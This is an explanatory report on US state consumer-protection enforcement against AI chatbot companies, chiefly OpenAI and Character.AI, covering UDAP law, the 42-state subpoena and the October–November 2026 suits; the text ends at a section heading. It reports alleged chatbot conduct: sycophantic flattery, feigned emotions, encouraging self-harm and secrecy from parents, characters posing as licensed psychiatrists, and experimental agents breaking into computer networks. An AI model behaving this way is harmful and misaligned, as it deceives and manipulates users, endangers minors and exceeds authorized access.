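# State Consumer-Protection Enforcement Against AI Chatbot Design: Advertising, Engagement, Minors and Sycophancy

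## State consumer-protection law and the chatbot investigations

Every US state has a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 2025 state attorneys general, the chief legal officers who investigate and sue under these laws, have used them against the companies behind AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The inquiries concern how companies design and sell the product: what OpenAI tells parents about safety, how ChatGPT treats children, how it keeps people coming back, whether it flatters them, and what role advertising plays. By early December 2026 at least twelve states had sued OpenAI. Eleven sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users, and California sued over the company's testing of autonomous AI agents. The states' claims in these suits are allegations.

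### What a UDAP law forbids

Lawyers call these statutes UDAP laws, short for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A typical one bans such practices in trade or commerce, lists some examples, such as winding back an odometer, and sets out who may enforce it. A deceptive practice is a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. Under the common modern test, an unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Some states also forbid unconscionable practices, which roughly means exploiting a consumer's lack of meaningful choice to impose grossly one-sided terms. Some treat the breach of another law, such as a privacy statute, as itself a UDAP violation, which lawyers call a predicate violation.

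If a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own tests show the chatbot discussing methods of self-harm with them, the state can call the advertisement deceptive. If the company's advertising had not mentioned teenagers, the state might still argue that releasing the chatbot in that condition was unfair, but it would have to show the injury and weigh it against the benefits.

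The wording of state consumer-protection laws comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The act, passed in 1914, created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and forbade "unfair methods of competition". In 1931 the Supreme Court held, in a case about an obesity remedy, that the FTC had to show harm to competition and could not act merely because a seller misled buyers. Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to Section 5 in 1938. Private citizens cannot sue under that section, and one federal agency could not police every local market, so in the 1960s and 1970s the states passed their own versions, known as "little FTC Acts". Many were based on a model law that the FTC helped to draft, and many direct state courts to follow the FTC's reading of Section 5, or at least to give it weight. Some states, however, forbid deception without any general ban on unfairness.

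Congress left the words open on purpose. The legislators who settled the final text in 1914 explained that "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field", and that a list of forbidden practices would be out of date at once. This breadth is the main attraction for a state facing a new technology. Taylor, Friedman and Waltz (2026), lawyers who advise companies on dealing with attorneys general, observe in *Compliance in the wild west* that state regulators need not wait for AI-specific legislation. But a company may learn that a design is unlawful only when a state sues over it. Taylor and colleagues also report that attorneys general regard enforcement actions and substantial settlements as the most effective way to regulate AI at this early stage. A settlement binds the company that signs it but produces no court ruling on what the statute means, so it gives other companies little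 guidance.

A family that blames a chatbot for a death would more likely sue in negligence or product liability. In negligence, the plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care and caused the injury by breaching it. In product liability, the plaintiff must prove that a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings caused the injury, and under strict liability need not show that the maker was careless. Both claims require proof that the company caused a particular person's injury, which is hard after a suicide because the defence can point to illness, family trouble or other causes. Product liability also raises the question of whether software that generates conversation is a "product". A UDAP claim is based on the company's conduct towards consumers generally, and it mostly avoids that question because UDAP laws usually cover services as well as goods.

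State cases and private lawsuits proceed in parallel and influence each other. Several states began investigating Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, after a 2024 wrongful-death suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The advocacy group Tech Justice Law had already helped bring a dozen private suits against OpenAI when it filed four more on October 14, 2026. Eight states announced their own suits the same day, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

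### What an attorney general can do

An attorney general usually starts by demanding records. UDAP laws allow the office to issue a subpoena (called a civil investigative demand in some states) before it files suit, based on suspicion rather than proof. Alabama did this in August 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks, including that of the AI company Hugging Face. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, meant to find out whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. An attorney general can read a company's internal files before deciding whether to sue and what to allege. Private plaintiffs normally have to file a complaint, and often have to defend it against a motion to dismiss, before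 they see those files.

A company can ask a court to narrow a subpoena or throw it out, and a state that receives inadequate answers has to go to court to get better ones. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. This is one side's account, and it comes from the case about AI agents and cyberattacks, but it suggests how long a fight over documents can last.

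A state that sues and wins can ask for several kinds of relief, including civil penalties, which the company pays to the state for breaking the law. Statutes usually cap the penalty per violation, so the total often depends more on how the court counts violations than on the cap. With a cap of $10,000 and a misleading safety claim that reached 50,000 teenagers, the maximum penalty is $10,000 if the court counts one violation and $500 million if it counts one per teenager. Oregon is seeking $2.035 billion in its November suit against OpenAI, according to the state Department of Justice's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). Judges generally have discretion to award much less than a state demands.

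Restitution returns what consumers paid. It suits a subscriber who bought a service on a false promise, but fits badly where most users pay nothing. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, may be the remedy with the largest effect on a chatbot. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a legal commentary by The Innovation Attorney, gives examples of what an injunction might require of OpenAI: age verification, a different way of holding users' attention, different responses to people in distress, and even changed training procedures.

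In many states the attorney general can win without proving that any particular consumer relied on a statement or was injured by it. The Innovation Attorney treats this as the starting point for understanding the OpenAI investigation. The test for deception is whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, so a state can act against a misleading advertisement on the day it appears. But a state that pleads unfairness under the modern test still has to show substantial injury to consumers, actual or likely, and a court deciding on restitution will usually want some connection to money that people lost.

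Attorneys general often investigate together. One office leads, the others share what they learn, and a single subpoena produces a common set of documents. But the fifty states have different statutes. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October used the same lawyers and large identical passages, but each filed separately in its own state's courts. Judges in Idaho and Arizona could therefore read much the same complaint and reach different results.

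### How a chatbot becomes a consumer product

A UDAP claim has to be based on something a company did, so it matters which features of a chatbot the company chose and which emerged from training without anyone choosing them.

Development begins with pretraining. Engineers train a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside the network to improve its predictions. The model can then continue almost any kind of text, including chemistry lessons, love letters and posts from suicide forums. The developer chooses what text to include and what to filter out, but nobody chooses the sentences the model will later produce.

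The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains the model towards answers that people rate highly. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores well. The company writes the instructions for the raters and decides which signals count as success. If it rewards the approval of ordinary users, it may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval by agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, four days after release, for roughly this reason. The Innovation Attorney notes that the company's own analysis blamed a reward based on user feedback.

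The company then adds system instructions, text that the software places before each conversation and the user normally does not see. These instructions can set the chatbot's name, its tone, the subjects it should avoid and whether it speaks as though it had feelings. They are written in ordinary sentences, and staff can change them without retraining the model. They give investigators unusually direct evidence of what the company meant the product to do.

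Memory, another design choice, saves details from earlier conversations, such as a food allergy or a divorce, and uses them in later ones so that users don't have to repeat them. The company decides whether memory is on by default, how long it lasts, and whether it works the same way for a fourteen-year-old. Memory makes a chatbot more useful and can also make it feel like a companion. Laws that California and New York passed in 2025 define an "AI companion" partly by whether it asks for and remembers past details, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) explains. Age checks, parental controls, break reminders and notifications are part of the app around the model, and engineers can also change those without retraining the model.

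Subscriptions also give a company a reason to keep people from cancelling, and advertising gives it a reason to want more conversations, because each one offers another place to show an advertisement and may reveal what the user is thinking of buying. These incentives don't prove that a company sacrificed its users' interests for revenue, since many good products earn money by being used often. To make that case, a state would need to know what the company measured, what its staff warned about, and which version of a feature it released after seeing the results. A reward signal or default setting is easier to trace to a company's decisions than a single strange reply, because choosing one tends to produce test results and internal messages.

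### The 42-state subpoena

Records of that kind are what a coalition of states went looking for in the summer of 2026. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sent the company a subpoena on Friday, June 12, acting for 42 states, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The Wall Street Journal had the story early, and Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes its list of the subjects on which the states wanted documents:

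- advertising
- user engagement and retention, that is, how much people use the product and whether they come back
- the handling of users' personal data, including data about their health
- the company's dealings with minors and with seniors
- the deep learning models themselves
- sycophancy in those models
- the company's policies

Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026), citing an unnamed source, gave nearly the same list but omitted sycophancy. Sycophancy is the striking item because it concerns how a model answers, whereas consumer-protection lawyers are already familiar with advertising, data and children. The request about models also matters because it could lead investigators to the training choices behind those answers. Seniors may appear beside minors because some states raise the penalty when a business harms older people.

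OpenAI confirmed the subpoena the next day, saying that it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would engage constructively with their offices. New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, which cites the New York Times. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company also said it had built age prediction, released parental tools and disallowed advertising that targets children. Those measures may help OpenAI defend itself against a claim of unfairness, but states can also compare its public statements about them with the documents they receive.

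The states disclosed little at first. The Associated Press wrote to a dozen attorneys general for details that weekend and had received no reply when Condon's report appeared. The timing still put pressure on OpenAI. The company had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation of $852 billion according to Stan (2026) in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, and a company selling shares to the public has to disclose material legal proceedings.

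The public actions that followed came from individual states. It is unclear whether documents from the joint subpoena have reached court. Bernard and Hendrix describe the October complaints as drawing on whistleblowers and OpenAI's own public admissions. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to those suits much as it had in June, saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

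### State actions from August 2025 to December 2026

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its notice to users, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (Character.AI Team, 2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. They said their investigation of Character.AI had identified potential consumer-protection and privacy violations, and warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access. In November, the number of attorneys general objecting rose to 42. According to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026), the private chat histories at stake come from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

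*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, its models and its brand, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. State regulators were still resisting the sale ahead of a December court hearing, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026).

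The main state actions, in order:

- August 2025: the National Association of Attorneys General warns technology companies about "predatory" AI products and children.
- December 2025: attorneys general of more than 40 states and territories write to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs".
- January 2026: Kentucky becomes the first state to sue Character.AI, Bloomberg Government reports.
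- January 2026: 35 attorneys general press xAI over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok, according to Taylor and colleagues.
- April 2026: Florida opens a criminal investigation of OpenAI after a campus shooting.
- June 1, 2026: Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.
- June 12, 2026: New York serves the subpoena on OpenAI for 42 states.
- By July 2026: Pennsylvania's Department of State takes Character.AI to court over chatbots posing as licensed doctors, Taylor and colleagues report.
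- August 24, 2026: Alabama announces its own subpoena to OpenAI.
- October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sue OpenAI.
- October 14, 2026: 40 attorneys general file their notice in the Character.AI bankruptcy.
- Late October 2026: Texas sues OpenAI and Altman, as reported in Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.
- November 16, 2026: California sues OpenAI over cyberattacks by its experimental agents.
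- November 17, 2026: Oregon sues OpenAI over children's safety and emotional dependence.
- November 24, 2026: 42 attorneys general oppose the sale of Character.AI's platform and chat histories.

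## Deception: safety claims, omissions and chatbots that pose as people

The eight suits filed on October 14, 2026 mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, and Texas alleged the same nine days later. California's November suit concerns AI agents, but it too accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Deception is a practical place for states to begin because a company's advertisements, app-store listing and help pages are public, and a state can present them to a judge without first establishing what chatbots do to people.

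### The elements of a deceptive practice

Courts often start from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter the FTC sent to Congress in October 1983. Under it, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and the misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect whether people choose a product or how they use it.

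The word "practice" matters for software because it covers conduct that involves no advertisement. The FTC also looks at the overall impression, so a series of literally true sentences can still deceive. A seller is not liable for every foolish reading, such as that of the few people who, in the FTC's example, might think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and generally treats claims about health or safety as material too, so a company that has called its chatbot safe for teenagers will have trouble arguing that the claim did not matter to parents.

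Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act, for example, forbids deception, misrepresentation and false promises in the sale or advertisement of merchandise, even if no one was misled, and it lets courts use the FTC's interpretations as a guide. In a 1981 case against Goodyear, an Arizona appeals court asked whether an advertisement would mislead the least sophisticated reader, which is easier for the state to prove than the FTC's reasonable-consumer test. The state must prove more for an omission, which counts only if the seller intended others to rely on it. Iowa has a similar rule for omissions, and it defines deception in terms of misleading a substantial number of consumers. In Kansas, an omission must be wilful. The eight states therefore face different tests on what OpenAI knew and did not disclose.

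### Facts, puffery and the audience

A boast that no reasonable buyer would take as fact is puffery, which is lawful. The usual test is whether anyone could check the statement. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a factual claim once the company's advertisements tied it to a comparison of sauce and dough. (Pizza Hut, which had sued, still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what people bought.)

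For a chatbot, "we care deeply about safety" is probably puffery. "Teen accounts do not receive instructions for self-harm" is plainly factual, because a tester could open a teen account and ask for them. Whether the word "safe" is puffery or a factual claim depends on the surrounding text. Superlatives don't always protect a company. The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued Uber over advertising that called its background checks "industry-leading" although the company did not fingerprint drivers. Uber settled in 2016 for up to $25 million.

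When a practice targets or mainly affects a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Its 1983 statement gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. In a chatbot case, the relevant group depends on which message the state challenges. A web page of advice for parents should be judged by how a reasonable parent would understand it, and a chatbot's reply to a fourteen-year-old by how a reasonable fourteen-year-old would.

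Deception is harder to prove when the people misled are adults with delusions or severe depression. OpenAI does not market ChatGPT to them in particular, and a belief that grows out of psychosis is difficult to call reasonable. A state would have to show that the practice mainly affects such people, or plead unfairness instead.

### From a false belief to a design

Deception law concerns false beliefs. It applies most simply to a product's design when a company makes a false claim about that design, such as "safe for teens", since the design itself is not obviously a statement. Texas settled a case of this type in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software uses generative AI to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is something false that the model makes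 up. The attorney general concluded that the figure was likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must either explain what any such metric means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. During that period it must also warn customers about harmful uses it knows of or should know of. A numerical claim is hard to defend as puffery, but this one depended on which errors the company chose to call severe. Pieces could comply with the settlement by changing what it told its customers, without improving its model.

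A state can also challenge a company's silence about a known risk. If a company advertises parental controls without disclosing that a child can avoid them by logging out, the advertisement is a half-truth, which is deceptive. When a company makes no relevant claim, its silence is at most a pure omission, which the FTC has generally treated as a question of unfairness.

The hardest part of an omission case is usually proving that the company knew of the problem, but the states have some evidence of that here. OpenAI wrote on its website in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. That statement is also a disclosure, so the parties would have to argue over whether a blog post counts as notice to a parent who has seen only the app-store page. The states had also raised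 the subject themselves in a December 2025 letter to OpenAI and other companies, which pointed to numerous incidents of harm (West Virginia Attorney General's Office, *West Virginia Sends Letter to A.I. Software Companies Demanding Safeguards*).

The most ambitious theory is that the design itself makes a false representation, as when a chatbot says it loves the user or has a medical licence. This theory also has the largest consequences for the product, because the company has to change what the chatbot generates, whereas it can correct a false advertisement by rewriting it and an omission by adding a warning.

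### The eight suits of October 14, 2026

Arizona's complaint contains the core argument, which the other seven states largely repeat. Kampmark (2026), in *Defective Products*, quotes it at length. Arizona alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe, reliable and suitable for teenagers, citing its "safe by default" messaging and its 13+ rating in the App Store, when the company had purposely designed it "to be overly agreeable and to feign human compassion". Among the claims that Arizona calls deceptive are:

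- that ChatGPT had age-appropriate protections for teenagers
- that it limited "risky or unsafe requests" and "sensitive content"
- that it encouraged critical thinking
- that it could manage personal finances, file tax returns and give reliable medical advice
- that it could do complex work like a "team of PhD-level experts", without human oversight.

Some of these statements would be much easier to disprove than others. Investigators can test whether a teen account limits sensitive content, and OpenAI's records should show how often the limits failed. The comparison with a team of experts sounds like puffery, although the assurance that nobody needs to check the work makes it more specific. Arizona's claims go back to November 2022, and models have improved a lot since then, so the state would have to show that each statement was false of the model on sale when OpenAI made the statement.

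Apple works out an app's age rating from the developer's answers to a questionnaire, but a parent could still reasonably take "13+" to mean that the app suits a thirteen-year-old.

The complaints also cite less direct reassurances. Bernard and Hendrix list OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The states may be able to prove that the company broke the pledge, but materiality looks harder to prove, since few parents can have chosen ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

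Iowa relies partly on other people's lawsuits for evidence that ChatGPT was unsafe. Its petition cites parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide, and others who say their teenage son died from a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Iowa will need records or witnesses to prove these allegations. Arizona says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

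Other evidence bears on what OpenAI knew. Bernard and Hendrix report that, besides the whistleblowers, the complaints cite guardrails that users can easily get around and a rapid series of releases with too little safety testing. This supports the states' claim that OpenAI did not adequately disclose known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that claim alongside the charge of misleading safety statements.

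The states differ most in the laws they use. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) gives the statutes for four of them. Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act and Kansas on its Consumer Protection Act, which forbids deceptive and unconscionable practices but has no general ban on unfair ones. Kansas therefore has fewer alternative claims if it fails to prove deception. West Virginia uses its consumer-protection laws.

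Nebraska uses its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. The first has the broad "unfair or deceptive" wording, while the second lists particular false statements, such as claiming benefits that a product lacks. The state had already sued TikTok for calling itself "family-friendly" and "safe" (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Hilgers Files Landmark Lawsuit Against TikTok in Nebraska State Court*). Montana adds a claim under state privacy law, and Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

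Florida's June complaint makes a similar attack, answering OpenAI's web page on parental controls with "Not so." Texas wrote its own petition and sued Sam Altman personally under the state's deceptive trade practices law. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, calls suing him personally unusual.

### OpenAI's response

In response to the October suits, OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. According to Levy's account of the statement, its safeguards for teenagers are "designed to reduce exposure" to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that they spend an average of less than 15 minutes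 a day on it.

In the same statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI also called its protections "industry-leading", conceded that "no system can be perfect", and said it wanted policies covering the whole industry rather than one company. In August 2026, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails and parental controls.

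Some of this answers the states' public rhetoric well. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said that there were no guardrails for conversations about suicide or self-harm, which is hard to reconcile with the safeguards that OpenAI describes. The main dispute is over how well those protections work and what the company said about them at the time. If an earlier statement was false when the company made it, safeguards introduced in August 2026 do not change that.

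The rule about parental permission is also weaker than it may sound, because a condition in the terms of use does not stop a child who ignores it. "Designed to reduce exposure" is much more careful wording than "safe by default". A state would find the more careful wording hard to prove false, but it reassures parents less.

The usage figures are a weak defense against a charge of deception. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also use it for company, and an average of 15 minutes can include a few very long sessions.

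### When a chatbot professes feelings

Anthropomorphic design means features that make a chatbot seem to be a person or have feelings. In the eight October complaints, the states use it mainly as evidence of motive. Bernard and Hendrix say the states cite the imitation of human emotion, together with sycophancy, to show that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

Texas pleads it as a deceptive act. Its petition alleges that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to win users' trust and keep them engaged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). The argument needs five premises:

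1. A chatbot's reply can count as a representation by the company that operates it.
2. Replies such as "I missed you" assert that the chatbot has feelings.
3. The assertion is false, or the company has no reasonable basis for it.
4. Reasonable members of the audience are likely to believe it.
5. The belief affects what they do, such as how long they stay, what they confide or whether they pay.

Two cases offer good support for the premise that a company is responsible for its chatbot's replies. In 2016 the FTC and a group of states settled with the operator of Ashley Madison, a dating site that had deceived men within the product itself, using fake profiles of women to persuade them to become paying members. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's incorrect information about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible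 for its own words. That ruling does not bind American courts, but they would find its reasoning familiar.

Many UDAP laws do not require an intent to deceive, so OpenAI could not end the case by objecting that nobody wrote or approved the offending sentence. It would still matter whether ChatGPT made emotional claims rarely and by accident, or regularly because of its training. In a June 2025 essay Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, wrote that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without giving it a fictional backstory or a fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence. This part of the Texas case is weak if ChatGPT generally behaves as the essay describes, but if internal tests show that it often does not, Texas can use the essay as evidence that OpenAI understood the danger.

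The meaning of the replies is also debatable. When a recorded voice on a telephone line apologises for a delay, nobody imagines that it is sorry, and much of a chatbot's warmth may be the same kind of politeness. The case for reading a reply as a literal claim is stronger when the reply is specific, for example when the chatbot says that it grew up in Ohio or has been lonely since the user's last visit.

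A chatbot's claim to have had a childhood in Ohio is false on any theory of consciousness, but its claim to be lonely is harder to disprove because there is no agreed scientific test for whether a machine has feelings. Consumer lawyers rarely face this problem. A state might avoid it by using the FTC's substantiation doctrine, under which a seller who makes an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. The state would then have to show only that the company had no reasonable basis for letting its product claim to be lonely.

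Whether users believe these claims is probably the central dispute. In a 2024 survey of 300 Americans by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experience, and people who used it more rated that possibility higher. So the view is not rare, but it is a much weaker belief than thinking that ChatGPT loves its user.

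In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and found that people confided in it even when they knew what it was. If users become attached to a chatbot they know is software, nobody has deceived them, even if the attachment is harmful. A state would then have to argue that the design is unfair.

The last premise is easier to support. A company can measure whether warmer replies lead to longer conversations or more subscriptions, and its test results could show that they do. The whole argument is most persuasive for a companion chatbot that gives a child a false life story, and least persuasive for a friendly reply to an adult about a spreadsheet.

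### Chatbots posing as professionals

Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI concerns chatbot characters that allegedly presented themselves as psychiatrists, claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences, and offered users assessments and treatment recommendations. Anyone can check a claim to hold a licence against the state's register, so it raises none of the questions about consciousness. Taylor and colleagues report that the state is seeking an injunction to stop the company from marketing or operating such characters as medical providers.

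The Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, brought the action under the rules on practising medicine without a licence. The department does not have to show that a reasonable consumer was likely to believe the character. Taylor and colleagues point out that regulators in nearly every state could take the same approach.

Character.AI had until September 1, 2026 to answer the complaint, and it filed for bankruptcy six weeks after that date. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but the law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so it need not stop Pennsylvania from seeking its injunction.

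Texas has approached the same conduct through consumer-protection law. In August 2025 its attorney general began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a tool for building chatbots, had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental-health services. The allegations included chatbots impersonating licensed professionals and inventing qualifications. California already banned falsely implying a health-care licence, and a law it passed the same year applies those bans to AI products.

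A company's own marketing can create the same false impression. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Taylor and colleagues expect states to treat as deceptive claims that an AI tool is an adequate substitute for a licensed professional. The FTC could quote DoNotPay's advertisement, but a state that relies on a chatbot character's replies has to show what users saw. On Character.AI, users create many of the characters, so the company can argue that the words are not its own.

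### Hard cases

Many chatbots display a short notice that they can make mistakes. The notice helps a company defend against a claim that it promised perfect accuracy, and a user who has read it has less excuse for relying on an unchecked tax figure. It helps much less against the other allegations. In the FTC's view, fine print does not cure a misleading headline. A reasonable reader would also think the notice refers to errors like wrong dates and bad arithmetic, not to encouragement to self-harm.

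Character.AI warns users more directly in its chats that everything the characters say is made up. But a character that insists it is a licensed psychiatrist contradicts that warning in the same chat. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable user, who might be an upset fifteen-year-old, would believe the warning or the character.

A persona that the user asked for is usually not misleading. Someone who tells a chatbot to play a ship's surgeon in a story knows that the surgeon is fictional. But a different person who finds a ready-made character called "Psychologist" may be misled if they don't know who created it or why. If a user stops playing and sincerely asks whether a real doctor is there, a false answer is misleading even if the conversation began as a game. Companies can easily test for this by asking the question in many ways and at different points in long conversations.

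The hardest case is a safety claim that holds for nearly everyone but fails for a few. In 1984 the FTC ruled on International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel on a driver who opened the fuel cap. The injury rate was below one in 100,000. The FTC held that the company's failure to warn was not deceptive, because the tractors were still reasonably fit for use. But it found the failure unfair, because the injuries were severe and the benefits of not warning drivers did not outweigh them.

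OpenAI could make a similar argument from its averages. But International Harvester had mostly kept quiet about the hazard, whereas the states say OpenAI made express promises. The legal test for an express promise is how many people it misled, which may be far more than the product hurt. If "safe for teens" leads most parents to believe the chatbot will not discuss suicide methods with their child, and it sometimes does, the claim has misled all of those parents, including those whose children never raised the subject.

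OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure counts people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, but it makes it difficult to call the situation too rare to mention. A narrower claim, such as that the safeguards block most harmful replies in testing but can fail in long conversations, would be much harder to attack as deceptive.

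## Unfairness and unconscionability: when the design itself is the violation

A company that makes few promises about its chatbot faces little risk under deception law, but a state can still challenge the chatbot's design as unfair. For example, a state could do so if the chatbot encouraged a depressed user to hide suicidal plans from their family, even if the company had never made any safety claims.

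### Two tests of unfairness

State courts use two main tests of unfairness, and both began at the FTC. The agency set out the older one in 1964, when it explained a rule on cigarette advertising. Under that test, courts consider whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. Courts in Illinois and Connecticut do not require all three. They can find a practice unfair because it meets one criterion to a high degree or all three to a lesser degree.

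The FTC dropped most of this test after a political defeat. In 1978 it proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at young children, partly because it considered such advertising unfair. The Washington Post accused the agency of trying to be a "national nanny", and Congress stopped it from issuing the rule on that ground. In December 1980 the FTC told Congress that it would no longer treat immorality as a separate basis for action and would concentrate on injury to consumers. Congress wrote the resulting test into the FTC Act in 1994. Under it, a practice is unfair only if:

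1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Public policy can still count as evidence under the modern test, but it cannot be the main reason for calling a practice unfair.

Iowa's statute contains a version of the modern test, and courts in Maine and Tennessee have adopted it. Courts in Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and Montana still use versions of the older one. The older test has generally survived where state courts had built a line of cases on it before the FTC adopted the modern one, while the modern test applies where a legislature or court later chose to follow the FTC. This pattern doesn't always hold. Connecticut's statute tells judges to be guided by the FTC, but its supreme court has kept the older test.

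The choice could matter a lot in the suits against OpenAI. If Iowa argues that a feature of ChatGPT is unfair, it has to address the feature's benefits. Montana can argue that the same feature offends public policy and is oppressive, and a judge there need not fully weigh its harms against its benefits.

### Unconscionability

Unconscionability comes from contract law, where it lets a judge refuse to enforce an outrageous bargain. Lawyers distinguish two kinds. Procedural unconscionability means that one party had no meaningful choice when making the bargain, perhaps because the important terms were in small print or no other seller would deal with that party. Substantive unconscionability means that the terms themselves unreasonably favour the other side.

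The classic unconscionability case, from 1965, involved a furniture store in Washington, D.C., that sold goods on instalments. Its contracts kept everything a customer had bought there as security until the customer had paid for all of it, so a woman who fell behind on a stereo could lose furniture she had bought years earlier. A federal appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce such a contract if they found it unconscionable.

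Some UDAP laws use a broader standard that fits chatbots better. Kansas tells judges to consider whether a supplier took advantage of consumers who could not protect their own interests for reasons such as ignorance or infirmity. Oregon forbids "unconscionable tactics", which include knowingly exploiting a customer's ignorance or infirmity. A state could apply this wording to a chatbot that keeps a confused or suicidal person talking, and would not need to point to any contract term. The wording is particularly useful in Kansas, which has no general ban on unfair practices.

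### Florida's complaint

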